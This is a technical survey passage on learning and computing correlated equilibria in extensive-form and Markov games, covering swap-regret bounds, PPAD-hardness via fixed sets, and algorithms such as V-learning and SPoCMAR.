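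Later work improved the dependence on T when all players use the same algorithm. *Faster No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated and Coarse Correlated Equilibria* (2022) reduced the error to order T^(−3/4), and *Near-Optimal Φ-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (2022) reduced it to order log T/T. These faster rates can come with a much worse dependence on the game tree. With 1,000 information sets, three moves at each and ε = 0.5, the T^(−3/4) result needs about 10^13 rounds on the worst trees, ignoring constants and powers of the game's length.

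Controlling only the EFCCE deviations reduces the computation in each round. For an EFCE, the player must find the stationary distribution of a Markov chain at the information sets it passes through. For an EFCCE, a trigger does not depend on the recommended move, and the 2022 work on the T^(−3/4) rate gives a formula for the fixed-point strategy.

Learners reach some equilibrium of the chosen kind, but its total payoff may be low. In games with chance moves and any number of players, it is NP-complete to decide whether an equilibrium reaches a given total payoff, whether the equilibrium is an NFCCE, EFCCE or EFCE. With two players and no chance moves, all three problems take polynomial time, because a polynomial number of constraints describes each set of equilibria.

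### Several deviations, and learning from play alone

Most of these methods assume that a learner sees what every move would have earned at every information set. *Sample-Efficient Learning of Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Song, Mei and Bai, 2022) gave the first algorithm that learns an approximate EFCE from a bounded number of played episodes, in which a player sees only its own information sets, moves and rewards.

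In a K-EFCE, a player hears the mediator's recommendations until it has overridden K of them. K = 0 gives NFCCE, where the player hears nothing, and K = 1 gives EFCE, where the player loses the mediator after its first deviation. If K is at least H, the number of steps in the game, the player hears every recommendation, as in the CE definition for Markov games, but can also remember the ones it overrode. The classes are strictly nested. For every K, there is a game of K + 1 steps with an exact K-EFCE in which a player would gain at least 1/3 if it could override one more recommendation before losing the mediator.

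An approximate EFCE is usually measured in one of two ways. One considers a single trigger at a time, and the other, the K = 1 definition, lets a player combine triggers at different points. In the card game, "if the advice on red is heads, guess tails" raises the probability of winning from 7/12 to 8/12, and so does "if the advice on red is tails, guess heads". Using both raises it to 9/12. The combined gain can be up to XA times as large as the gain from a single trigger, so the same ε means different things under the two measures. The exact equilibria are the same under both.

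At each information set, the algorithm by Song and colleagues runs one learner that must have low regret for each possible history of recommendations. The algorithm weights each round by the probability that the player's own strategy would have produced that history. There are about A^K histories, so the number of rounds needed includes a factor of A^K. The method builds on extensive-form regret minimisation, which Morrill and others published in 2021 for any rule that changes moves independently at each information set. The number of rounds needed was proportional to X² in the older analysis and is proportional to X in the new one.

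The next table uses X = 1,000, A = 3, H = 5 and ε = 0.5. It leaves out constants, logarithms, powers of H and the number of players.

| Deviating player hears | Rounds if it sees every payoff | Episodes if it sees only its own play |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (NFCCE) | X/ε² = 4,000 | XA/ε² = 12,000 |
| advice until its first deviation (EFCE) | XA/ε² = 12,000 | XA²/ε² = 36,000 |
| all advice (K = H) | XA^H/ε² = 972,000 | XA^(H+1)/ε² = 2.9 million |

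For comparison, the bound for the original trigger-regret algorithm is X²A²/ε², or 36 million rounds.

To learn from play alone, a player has to visit information sets that its current strategy rarely reaches. Choosing moves uniformly at random does this badly. If a left turn leads to 90 later information sets and a right turn to 10, a player who takes each turn with probability 1/2 and then spreads evenly reaches each one on the left with probability 1/180 and each one on the right with probability 1/20. Song and colleagues choose each turn in proportion to the number of information sets behind it, so here the player goes left with probability 0.9 and reaches all 100 equally often. The player needs to know the shape of its own tree, but not the rewards or the other players' strategies. It then divides each observed loss by the probability of having reached that point, which makes the estimate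 correct on average.

The guarantee applies to the joint policy that picks one of the learned strategies at random. It does not bound regret during training, because the players are following the exploratory strategies. The dependence on X is optimal for every K. For NFCCE, the number of episodes matches a lower bound of order XA/ε², apart from logarithms and powers of H. For EFCE, the upper bound is larger by a factor of A, and we cannot tell from the lower bound whether this factor is necessary. The same question is open for the CE bounds in Markov games.

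### Linear rules

A trigger deviation is a linear function of the strategy. It keeps the entries that the trigger does not affect and spreads the entry for the triggering move over the continuation, so it never multiplies two entries together. Linear swap regret covers all linear rules that turn strategies into strategies. These include rules in which a player acts on the advice for a situation it is not in, such as a player with a red card following the advice for black. If all players keep linear swap regret low, the record of play approaches a linear correlated equilibrium, as Farina and Pipis showed in 2023.

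In a one-shot game, linear swap regret is ordinary swap regret, because a linear rule is a list of replacements, one per action. In other strategy regions, the parts of the rule can't be chosen independently, because the rule must keep every strategy inside the region. For general regions, learning directly over the set of all such rules is computationally intractable. In 2025, Daskalakis and others found an efficient algorithm that avoids this problem, but it needs at least about d⁸/ε² rounds when a strategy has d numbers. A 2026 method by Anagnostides and colleagues needs about d²/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is a million rounds instead of 10^18. A one-shot game with 100 actions takes about 46,000 rounds at the same ε.

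The newer method tracks the average of the products of the learner's strategy and the losses it faced. It compares this average with a target set of the averages a learner would produce by always playing a best reply to the losses. In each round it solves a small zero-sum game and plays the resulting strategy. Playing this strategy guarantees that the distance to the target set shrinks like 1/√T. No linear rule can gain at a point in the target set, so the distance bounds the linear swap regret.

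The same distance also controls profile swap regret, which must be low to keep an opponent from earning more than its Stackelberg value. Low linear swap regret alone is not known to guarantee this, as Arunachaleswaran and colleagues point out, so a learner facing a patient opponent benefits from keeping both kinds of regret low. Before learning starts, the method has to reshape the strategy region to be roughly round, which may be slow for some regions.

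The matching lower bound, of order d√T, uses a region that combines a diamond with a cube. In the diamond part, an adversary forces the learner either to accept regret or to keep moving among many corners. If the learner keeps moving, a rule can use the information in those moves to choose better strategies in the cube part in hindsight. The bound does not show that learners on game trees need as many rounds, because trees produce more specialized regions.

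### Rules that combine recommendations

The last row of the card-game table needs a rule that is not linear. Let r be 1 if the advice for red is tails and 0 if it is heads, and define b the same way for black. On red, the winning rule guesses tails exactly when (1 − r)·b = 1. The rule has degree two because it multiplies two pieces of advice. A rule of degree k can combine the advice for up to k situations.

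The number of rounds a learner needs depends on how many numbers describe a rule. Suppose a player receives one of 20 cards and has two moves. A linear rule can base the move for each card on 20 pieces of advice, one per card. A rule of degree two can also use the 190 products of two pieces, and a rule of degree three the 1,140 products of three. With a constant term and a separate formula for each card, these rules take about 420, 4,200 and 27,000 numbers to describe. A learner over a set of rules with D dimensions can keep its total regret after T rounds to about √(DT). Ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs about 42,000, 420,000 and 2.7 million rounds to bring its average regret down to ε = 0.1. For a fixed degree, the dimensions and the rounds both grow polynomially with the size of the game tree.

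Nonlinear rules create a second problem, because finding a strategy that such a rule leaves unchanged can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. The learner avoids this by playing a random mix of strategies that the rule leaves nearly unchanged on average. It can find such a mix by starting from any strategy, applying the rule repeatedly to get a sequence of L strategies, and picking one of them at random. Applying the rule to the whole mix moves each strategy to the next one in the sequence, so the mix loses only the first strategy and gains one new one. The average therefore changes by at most 1/L of the largest distance between two strategies.

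For example, in the card game, one rule changes the guess on red as above and leaves the guess on black alone. It turns the plan "heads on red, tails on black" into "tails on both" and vice versa, so it leaves an even mix of the two plans unchanged.

Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, credit Zhang and others (2025) with an efficient learner for every set of rules with polynomially many dimensions, including all rules of a fixed degree. The 2025 work also computes such equilibria directly in time polynomial in log(1/ε), while learners need a number of rounds polynomial in 1/ε. The response-based method described above extends to these rules with lower regret than the 2025 algorithm, and it controls profile swap regret at the same time. According to Anagnostides and colleagues, the resulting equilibrium is the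 strongest known that can be computed efficiently in general games of this type, given suitable access to the strategy region.

But the degree cannot grow with the tree. With 20 cards, rules of degree 20 can use every combination of advice, so the move for a single card can depend on 2^20 terms, or about a million.

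## Can any learner rule out every deviation from a whole plan?

Without a limit on the degree, a deviation can be any rule that turns one whole plan into another. The normal-form correlated equilibrium (NFCE) covers all of these rules. Learners cannot efficiently reach an NFCE to high accuracy by keeping their own regret low. An algorithm that sees the whole game does not have to learn it round by round. Whether such an algorithm can compute an NFCE efficiently depends on the kind of game, and is still unknown for games on a tree.

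### What learners achieve at a fixed accuracy

The learners restarted at several time scales, which control swap regret in one-shot games, also control it when each plan counts as one action. The number of rounds they need depends on the logarithm of the number of plans, which is at most proportional to Z in a tree with Z endings. According to Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *A Lower Bound on Swap Regret in Extensive-Form Games*, the learners reach an average swap regret of ε in about Z^(1/ε) rounds, up to constants and logarithms in the exponent, with polynomial work in each round. For any fixed ε, they therefore reach an ε-NFCE in polynomial time. This was the first polynomial-time method of any kind for approximating an NFCE in games on a tree.

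The exponent makes the method impractical at finer accuracy. In a tree with 1,000 endings and ε = 0.1, the guarantees that Daskalakis and colleagues compare require about 10^5 rounds for a normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium and 10^8 for an extensive-form or linear correlated equilibrium. The guarantee for a normal-form correlated equilibrium (NFCE) requires 10^30 rounds, even if the exponent is exactly 1/ε.

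### Random plans that hide a one-shot game

The 2023 lower bounds show that a learner cannot avoid such growth in one-shot games. They do not carry over directly to trees, because they rely on an environment that can give every action any payoff. In a tree, payoffs are linear in the numbers that describe a strategy, so two plans that agree almost everywhere earn almost the same, and the environment has far fewer ways to hurt the learner.

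Daskalakis and colleagues get around this with a small tree. The learner first picks one of several branches. The environment then presents one of q situations, and the learner answers with one of two moves. A plan is a branch and a list of q answers. Each round has a target plan. A learner that picks a different branch from the target's gets 0. If it picks the target's branch, its payoff is the share of its answers that match the target minus the share that do not. This payoff is linear in the strategy.

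Before play starts, the environment draws one random target plan for each action of the hard one-shot game. Two random plans agree in about half of the situations, so a target plan earns 1 when it is the current target and close to 0 when another plan is. With q = 6,400 situations, there is a 99% probability that a million random plans all earn within 0.1 of zero whenever another of them is the target. The small tree then contains a near-copy of a one-shot game with a million actions, and the number of actions that fit grows exponentially with q.

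The proof shows that a learner cannot do much better in the tree than in the one-shot game, even by playing plans that resemble several targets at once. It does this by translating any tree learner into a one-shot learner. Given a plan, the translation finds the last target on that branch, in the environment's order, that the plan noticeably resembles. The one-shot learner plays the matching action with a probability equal to the payoff the plan would earn against that target, and otherwise plays an action that never earns a payoff. The other targets do not matter, because on each branch the environment goes through its targets in a fixed order without returning to earlier ones, and the learner has not yet seen the later ones, which are random. The translated learner has about the same swap regret as the tree learner, and by the one-shot bound this is at least of order 1/(log T)^6 after T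 rounds.

The size of the tree follows from this number. The random plans may resemble one another by no more than the regret itself, which takes about (log T)^13 situations. With about log T branches, the tree has on the order of (log T)^14 endings. Solving for T gives the theorem: an average swap regret of ε takes at least

exp(c · min{Z^(1/14), ε^(−1/6)}) rounds

for some constant c. The environment fixes all its payoffs in advance, and the bound holds however much computing power the learner has.

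For a tree with 10^14 endings and ε = 10^−6, the formula gives about 22,000 rounds if c is set to 1, so it gives almost no information about games of practical size. It does show that no learner can have a guarantee that is polynomial in both the size of the tree and 1/ε, although learners for all the weaker classes in the comparison do. Anagnostides and colleagues include the result in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, where they state that reaching an average swap regret of 1/poly(d) takes a number of rounds exponential in a power of d, the dimension of the strategy set. They mention that Fishelson and others have since used the result to derive an exponential lower bound for calibrated forecasting in high dimensions, so the older route to correlated equilibrium through calibration has the same limitation.

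The theorem is about a guarantee that holds against every environment. Players who all run the same algorithm face a more predictable environment, and the bound does not establish how long they would need.

### Why computing an equilibrium is a separate question

In a one-shot game, a linear program finds a correlated equilibrium without any learning. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden extended this in 2008 to many games with exponentially long payoff tables. But their method, "ellipsoid against hope", requires each player to have only polynomially many plans, a condition that fails in game trees, routing games and most games with several steps. They asked what happens without this condition, and the question stayed open for years.

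Part of the difficulty was that nobody knew how to prove such a problem hard. The standard proofs of PPAD-hardness, which show that a problem is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, do not work when the solutions form a convex set. Correlated equilibria form a convex set because any mixture of two of them is also a correlated equilibrium.

*Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues, October 2026) gave the first hardness proof of this kind. It shows that computing an approximate correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete in polytope games, where strategy regions have flat sides and payoffs are linear. This makes the problem exactly as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. An earlier version, from May 2026, had linked the problem only to finding fixed points of contractions, which researchers believe is hard but have not shown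 to be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

### An imitation game and its fixed sets

The proof starts with a game in which two players each choose a point in a d-dimensional cube, x and y. A continuous map f sends the cube into itself. Player 1 wants to be close to y, and player 2 wants to be close to f(x):

u₁(x, y) = −‖x − y‖² and u₂(x, y) = −‖y − f(x)‖².

In a Nash equilibrium without randomness, x = y = f(x), so x is a fixed point of f. Finding such a point, even approximately, is PPAD-hard.

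The solver learns less from a correlated equilibrium. With squared distances, the best reply to an uncertain target is the target's average. So each recommendation x must equal the average of y given x, and each recommendation y must equal the average of f(x) given y. Every recommended x is therefore a weighted average of the images f(x′) of recommended points. Anagnostides and colleagues call a finite set of points with this property a fixed set. A fixed set with only one point is a fixed point of f, and a cycle, in which f sends each point to the next, is also a fixed set.

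A one-dimensional example is f(x) = 2x − 1/2, cut off at 0 and 1. Its fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. The points 1/4 and 3/4 form a fixed set, because f sends them to 0 and 1, and 3/4 is 3/4 of the way from 0 to 1. They also come from a correlated equilibrium in which the mediator tells player 1 either 1/4 or 3/4 and player 2 roughly 0.15 or 0.85. Both 1/4 and 3/4 are 1/4 away from the nearest fixed point, so an algorithm could find this equilibrium without finding a fixed point. The hardness of finding fixed points therefore does not by itself show that finding a correlated equilibrium is hard.

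### Using the same weights at every scale

The remedy is to change the map so that its fixed sets give the fixed points away. Replace f by

f_α(x) = (1 − α)x + αf(x),

which moves a point only a fraction α of the way towards f(x). It has the same fixed points as f.

This is enough for cycles. Each step of a cycle of f_α has length at most α, so a cycle of k points fits into a region of size kα. If α is tiny, f moves all these points by nearly the same amount in nearly the same direction. The steps around a cycle add up to zero, so this common displacement must be close to zero, and every point on the cycle is nearly fixed. For example, if f never increases the distance between two points and α = 0.00005, then f moves each point on a cycle of up to 100 points by at most 0.01.

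Counterexamples are harder to find for weighted averages because the weights can depend on α. In the example, f_α pushes 3/4 up a little and 1/4 down a little. At each point, giving the other point's image a weight of 1/22 when α = 0.1, or 1/202 when α = 0.01, cancels the push. So {1/4, 3/4} is still a fixed set however small α is.

But no weight works for both values of α. With a weight of 1/22 and α = 0.01, averaging pulls the two points together more strongly than the map can push them apart, and the only solutions have both points at the same fixed point of f. The proof therefore applies the map to many copies of the cube at once, with a different α for each copy. A fixed set of the combined map is a fixed set in every copy, and the weights must be the same in all of them. As α goes to zero with the weights held constant, each point becomes a weighted average of the others. A point at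 the outer edge of the set can be such an average only if the others coincide with it, so the set shrinks to a single fixed point of f.

The strength of the theorem depends on how many copies are needed, and a number proportional to log k is enough. We can treat the weights as a random walk on the k points and take longer walks as α falls. The entropy of a walk's endpoint never decreases as the walk gets longer, and it is at most log k. So with r copies, lengthening the walk adds at most (log k)/r to the entropy in at least one copy. In that copy, the longer walk ends on essentially the same points as the shorter one. The shorter walk has not had time to go far, so these points lie close together.

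The six authors had worked on fixed sets for most of a year and could prove hardness only for sets of constant size in low dimensions. They gave these partial results to OpenAI's model GPT-6.0 Astra, which found the multi-scale argument. They then simplified the proof.

### How many profiles may the answer list?

The resulting theorem is that, for every C, there is a c such that finding a d^(−c)-correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard if the equilibrium must list at most d^C strategy profiles. This holds even with two players and payoffs like those in the imitation game.

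The condition is there because approximate fixed sets are easy to find if the list may be long. One can start at any point, apply f about 1/ε times and give all the visited points equal weight. Each point is the image of the one before it, so only the two ends of the sequence fail to match, and they have little weight. The resulting set need not give an equilibrium. For f(x) = 1 − x, the points 0 and 1 form a fixed set, but the only correlated equilibrium of the imitation game has both players at 1/2. Still, the construction shows that a proof through fixed sets needs some limit on the length of the list.

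The exponent c grows with C, so a method whose running time and output size grow polynomially with 1/ε might still exist. But a method whose running time is polynomial in d and in the number of digits of accuracy, as in one-shot games, would make every problem in PPAD solvable in polynomial time. The hardness also extends to algorithms that output a program for sampling from the equilibrium instead of a list, as long as the accuracy is fine enough for the number of profiles involved.

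The constants in the proof are extreme. If f never increases distances, the goal is a point that f moves by at most 0.1, and the set may have up to a million points, the proof's explicit choices require over a million copies of the cube and an accuracy of about 10 to the power −8.4 million. Like the bound for learners, the theorem establishes how the difficulty grows.

A related bound holds without any assumption about PPAD. Under the same limits on accuracy and length, an algorithm that can only query the payoffs of strategy pairs it chooses needs a number of queries exponential in d/log d.

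### From squares to polytopes, and the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture

The imitation game has squared distances in its payoffs, which polytope games do not allow, so Anagnostides and colleagues move the squares into the constraints. Repeatedly folding the interval from 0 to 1 in half gives a piecewise linear curve that follows x² closely, and each fold needs only one extra variable and a few inequalities. Ten folds give 1,024 straight pieces and an error below 3 × 10^−7. The player's payoff falls linearly in one more variable, which the constraints keep at or above the curve. The player therefore keeps that variable as low as possible, so the penalty is in effect x². Additional players whose only incentive is to copy x handle the products of several coordinates of x in the map f, and a constant number of these players is enough.

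In this form the theorem needs either exponentially small accuracy or one further fact. The hard maps come from circuits of simple gates that add, scale or compare numbers between 0 and 1, and finding values that satisfy every gate approximately is PPAD-hard. But the distance to a fixed point averages over all coordinates, so a small distance can still leave a few gates badly wrong. To exclude this, the proof has to require a distance of order 1/d, which raises the number of copies so much that the final accuracy becomes exponentially small. The further fact would be that satisfying just most of the gates is already hard. A constant distance would then be enough, and the accuracy would be polynomial.

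That is the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein proposed in 2016. *PCP* stands for probabilistically checkable proofs, a theory behind similar results for other problems. As stated in *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026), the conjecture is that, for some constants ε and δ, finding values that satisfy a share 1 − δ of the gates to within ε is PPAD-hard. OpenAI published a proof, *The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture: a quasilinear reduction*, on September 25, 2026. It covers the original, stronger form, in which the circuit may be only slightly larger than the problem it encodes. The proof implies that finding approximate correlated equilibria of polytope games is PPAD-hard at polynomial accuracy too.

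The papers that use the statement still list it as an assumption. Anagnostides and colleagues do so in their November 17 version. Panageas, Shein and colleagues (2026) also assume it in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models*, because they need it for a result about markets that assign goods, such as dormitory rooms, without money.

### Games on a tree remain open

None of this settles the question for game trees, the case it began with. A tree also gives each player a polytope of strategies, but its constraints require only that the numbers for the moves at an information set add up to the number for the move that led there. The folding constraints in the hardness proof are not of this kind, and nobody has found a way to imitate them in a tree.

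Computing an NFCE of a game on a tree is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. For any fixed ε, an ε-approximate NFCE can be computed in polynomial time. Learners with low swap regret against every environment cannot achieve a running time polynomial in 1/ε. Whether another kind of algorithm can is an open question, even for two players.

### An algorithm for Markov games

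Markov games, where every player sees the state, turned out to be easier. In *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games*, Anagnostides and colleagues give an algorithm that computes an ε-NFCE in time S(AH/ε)^O(n) for n players, apart from a factor for the length of the numbers in the input. S counts the states of each step separately. For a fixed number of players, this is polynomial in the size of the game and 1/ε. No earlier method for NFCE had achieved this for a class of games beyond one-shot games.

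The algorithm rests on constant-expectation correlated equilibria, which Sorin introduced in 1998 under another name. Formally, every player i has a value vᵢ such that

E[uᵢ(a) | aᵢ = b] = vᵢ for every action b that the mediator may recommend to i.

Suppose two drivers both keep left or both keep right, with equal probability, and each gets a payoff of 1 either way. This is a constant-expectation equilibrium, although the drivers' choices depend on each other. If the payoff when both keep right is only 1/2, the same distribution is still a correlated equilibrium but no longer has constant expectation. Aumann's equilibrium of Chicken also lacks constant expectation, because a player expects 7 after "dare" and 4 after "yield".

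With the total reward of an episode scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Set η = ε/H and begin at the last step.
2. At each state, form a one-shot game whose payoffs are the immediate rewards plus the average recorded value of the next state.
3. Guess a value ℓᵢ for each player from the grid 0, η, 2η, …, 1. Use a linear program to look for a correlated equilibrium in which player i's expected payoff after every possible recommendation lies between ℓᵢ and ℓᵢ + η. Try guesses until one works, and record the ℓᵢ as the players' values for this state.
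4. Move one step back and repeat. At the end, draw the recommendations for all states independently and hand each player its complete policy.

The guessing is necessary because vᵢ would otherwise multiply unknown probabilities, making the program nonlinear. Some guess always works, because any Nash equilibrium meets the condition.

With two players, 10 states at each of 5 steps, 10 actions per player and ε = 0.1, there are 51 guesses per player. That gives at most 2,601 linear programs for each state and step, or about 130,000 in total, and each program has 100 unknown probabilities. With ten players, a single state can require 10^17 programs with 10^10 unknowns each.

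### Why backward induction now works

Independent draws and constant expectation together solve the problem in the Bach or Stravinsky example. Because the draws are independent, a player who has read its whole policy still faces an ordinary single-agent decision problem, so no deviation does better than the best policy that depends only on the step and the state.

Constant expectation limits what this deviation can gain. At the last step, obeying earns at least ℓᵢ whatever the recommendation, and deviating earns at most ℓᵢ + η. One step earlier, the recorded value of the next state therefore understates what a deviating player can earn by at most η, and never overstates what an obeying player earns. The tolerance at this earlier state adds another η. Over H steps, the best deviation beats obeying by at most Hη = ε. This bound holds for every policy a player might read, not only on average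 over the policies, so the guarantee is somewhat stronger than the definition of an ε-NFCE requires.

### Why many players make it hard again

The running time is exponential in the number of players. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that this is hard to avoid if the mediator draws its recommendations independently at different states. From any one-shot game with n players, they build a Markov game with two steps, n + 1 states and n + 1 players. Any NFCE of this Markov game that uses independent draws yields a constant-expectation equilibrium of the one-shot game, which is PPAD-hard to compute when there are many players.

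The exact form of the argument for the last claim is short. Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard in games where each player has two actions, 0 and 1, and a player's payoff is the sum of payoffs from separate two-player games with a few neighbours. Let D be a player's payoff from action 1 minus the payoff from action 0, given what the neighbours do. If we change the payoffs to 1/2 + D/4 for action 0 and 1/2 + D/2 for action 1, action 1 is still better exactly when D is positive.

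In a correlated equilibrium, a player who hears 0 must expect D to be at most zero, so its new payoff is at most 1/2. A player who hears 1 must expect D to be at least zero, so its payoff is at least 1/2. If the two expected payoffs have to be equal, both are 1/2, and D averages zero in both cases. A player who sometimes hears 0 and sometimes hears 1 is therefore indifferent between the two actions. Because payoffs are sums over neighbours, the average of D depends only on how often each neighbour plays each action. If all players keep these frequencies but randomise independently, they are in a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

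For NFCE in Markov games, this gives PPAD-hardness at an accuracy of order 1/n with two actions per player. With three players and a constant number of states, the problem is PPAD-hard when the accuracy is exponentially small, so the algorithm's polynomial dependence on 1/ε could not be improved to a polynomial dependence on log(1/ε).

The two results might not apply to a mediator that correlates its recommendations across states. Nobody has yet found an algorithm for such a mediator, or one that lets the players learn an NFCE of a Markov game. The existing algorithm is a single program that needs all the rewards and transition probabilities in advance.

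## When is even the coarse guarantee out of reach?

How hard it is to find a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) of a Markov game depends on the form the joint policy must take. V-learning finds a CCE efficiently, but the players need a shared random seed to play it. Either of two natural requirements makes the problem as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. The first is that play depends only on the current state. The second is that the CCE is a mixture of a moderate number of policies under which the players randomise independently, which is the kind of record independent learners produce.

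### Three forms of a joint policy

The difference is clearest in discounted games, which have no last step. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a factor γ below 1. A stationary Markov policy uses the same joint-action probabilities every time it is in a given state. A step-dependent Markov policy may change them from step to step, and a history-dependent policy may base them on everything that has happened so far.

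Stationary policies are the most compact. With 10 states and two players who have 10 actions each, a stationary policy takes 1,000 probabilities, one for each joint action in each state. A step-dependent policy for an endless game would take infinitely many, but discounting makes late steps matter little. If payoffs are scaled so that no total exceeds 1, log(1/ε)/(1 − γ) steps are enough for accuracy ε, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this is 46 steps and 46,000 probabilities.

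V-learning's output has neither of these simple forms. Its players replay recorded visits, and the visit they draw at one step limits which ones they can draw at the next, so their play at a state depends on earlier draws. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) classifies these policies as history-dependent and correlated. The players also need the shared seed whenever they play.

*The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* gives an algorithm, SPoCMAR, that learns a step-dependent Markov CCE by working backwards from the last step. At each step, the players start new bandit learners in every state, use earlier policies to reach those states, and let the learners play one another. The recorded joint actions become the policy for that state and step. Unlike in V-learning, the value of the next state does not change during learning, because the policies for later steps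 are already fixed.

The players still have to reach every state that matters. SPoCMAR keeps a policy for each state it has learned to reach and gives all other states the highest possible value, which attracts the players to them. It repeats the backward pass until the resulting policy no longer reaches any new state often enough.

This simpler output takes about H¹⁰S³A/ε³ episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the earlier example with 10 states, 5 steps, 10 actions and ε = 0.5, that is about 8 × 10^11, compared with 1.25 million for V-learning. The bound does not grow exponentially with the number of players. The players still need a shared draw at each state to pick the same recorded round.

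### Why one fixed rule per state is hard to find

A small game shows what goes wrong when the policy must be stationary. Player 1 moves in state X and player 2 moves in state Y. The mover either stays in the current state or passes, which takes the game to the other state. The discount factor is 1/2.

| State and move | Reward of player 1 | Reward of player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X, stay | 1 | 0 |
| X, pass | 0 | 5 |
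| Y, stay | 5 | 1 |
| Y, pass | 0 | 0 |

If the game had a last step, backward induction would solve it. With one step left, both players stay. With two left, player 1 passes, because player 2 will then stay in Y and player 1 will collect 5. With three left, player 2 also passes to collect 5 when player 1 passes in X. With four left, player 1 goes back to staying, because player 2 would pass in Y. With five left, both stay again, and the pattern repeats every four steps.

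A step-dependent policy can follow this cycle, but a stationary one cannot. In the only stationary policy from which neither player would deviate in either state, both players stay with probability 1/2. Player 1 then expects a total of 2 in X whether it stays or passes, and player 2 expects 2 in Y either way. The two probabilities depend on each other, so an algorithm has to find both at once.

A mediator cannot make this easier. In X, player 2's action affects neither the rewards nor the next state, so correlating it with player 1's action changes nothing. A stationary Markov policy also draws actions afresh at every visit, which rules out correlation between visits. Replacing the joint draw in each state with independent draws from each player's marginal distribution therefore leaves all payoffs and all gains from deviating unchanged, so every stationary Markov CCE in a turn-taking game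 yields a Nash equilibrium.

*The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* uses this to prove that finding a stationary Markov CCE is PPAD-hard, even with two players who take turns, a discount factor of 1/2 and a constant ε. In the example, player 1's best move in X depends on whether player 2 stays in Y with a probability above or below 1/2. The proof builds small groups of states with similar dependencies. Each group simulates one gate of the circuits described earlier, with the probabilities in the states representing the numbers, so an equilibrium gives values that approximately satisfy every gate.

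This argument needs the "perfect" condition, which must hold in every state. The non-perfect notion is weaker because it allows mistakes in states that play rarely reaches. For this notion, the 2022 proof needed either an accuracy proportional to 1/S or the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. OpenAI's proof of the conjecture shows that the weaker notion is also hard to compute at constant accuracy.

Weakening the guarantee against deviations does not remove the difficulty of finding an equilibrium whose recommendations cannot depend on the step. In games with a last step and a fixed number of players, the algorithm of Anagnostides and colleagues finds even an approximate NFCE, but it uses recommendations that depend on the step.

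### When one player controls the state

Finding a stationary CCE can be hard even in games that, unlike turn-taking games, leave room for useful correlation. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* shows this for games in which both players act in every state and affect the rewards, but only one of them, the controller, affects the next state. A CCE in these games can be correlated without reducing to a Nash equilibrium. Finding a stationary one is still PPAD-complete with two actions per player, for any fixed discount factor that is at least 1/16 and less than 1.

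The proof again simulates a circuit, this time with one state per circuit value. The controller earns 1 when the other player plays 1, and the other player earns 1 for matching the controller's action. In the state for a NOT gate's output, the controller moves to the input's state by playing 0 and to an end state worth 1/2 by playing 1.

With γ = 1/16 and totals scaled to at most 1, the input's state is worth at least 45/64 to the controller if the other player plays 1 there at least three quarters of the time, and at most 19/64 if the other player plays 1 there at most a quarter of the time. The controller therefore prefers 0 when the input is 1, and 1 when the input is 0.

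The other player then has to copy the controller's choice, and unconditional deviations are enough to enforce this. Suppose the controller plays 1 with probability at least 15/16, but the other player does so with probability at most 3/4. If the other player always played 1, the chance of a match would rise by at least 1/8, which would add at least 15/128 to that player's scaled payoff. The later loss is at most 8/128, so the deviation is profitable.

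This proves hardness for the perfect condition when ε is below 1/65,536. If the condition has to hold only at the start, the proof of hardness at constant accuracy assumes a version of the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture for the simpler circuits that the proof uses.

The same games have a CCE of another form that learners can find efficiently. The players draw one pair of stationary policies at the start and follow it throughout. The controller's payoff is linear in how often it takes each action in each state, and the other player cannot change these frequencies, so both can run efficient external-regret learners. The single draw correlates their play across states, which a stationary Markov joint policy cannot do. However, the guarantee covers only deviations to stationary policies, and a player with memory might work out which pair was drawn.

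### Mixtures of a few independent policies

Independent learners face this problem in general Markov games. In each episode, every player picks a policy without a shared random seed, so T episodes produce a mixture of T product policies. As in one-shot games, the mixture is an approximate CCE if every player has low regret against all policies. Foster and colleagues call such an equilibrium sparse when T is not too large, and show that finding one is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. They prove this by turning any two-player one-shot game into a Markov game.

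1. The players repeat the one-shot game H times, with payoffs divided by H. The state records their previous actions.
2. A deviating player watches its opponent's first moves and uses exponential weights over the T recorded policies to predict the next ones. After a number of steps that grows only with log T, the predictions are nearly as good as if the player knew which policy the opponent was following.
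3. The player then plays its best reply to each prediction. If no recorded policy came close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game in any state and step, at least one of the two players would gain by doing this, and the mixture would not be a CCE.
4. At least one of the H·S·T recorded pairs of strategies is therefore an approximate Nash equilibrium, and a program can find it by checking them all.

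The argument breaks down only if T is so large that H steps cannot reveal the policy, which takes a T exponential in H.

The theorem for two players covers Markov policies and assumes that PPAD-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. It applies even to a central program that knows the whole game, so no efficient method can give all independent learners low regret against every policy. But the theorem describes large games. With ε = 0.1 and a million episodes, its explicit condition is met only when each player has about 44,000 actions and the game has about as many steps.

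If the recorded policies can depend on the history, the other players could detect a deviation and punish it, much as in tit-for-tat. To prevent this, Foster and colleagues add a third player who names another player and an action. The third player receives whatever the named player would gain by switching to that action, and the named player loses the same amount. The third player can always avoid a loss, so punishment does not work. Whether the problem is also hard for two players with history-dependent policies remained open. The proof does not extend to that case in the obvious way, because Littman and Stone's 2005 algorithm efficiently finds Nash equilibria of repeated two-player games.

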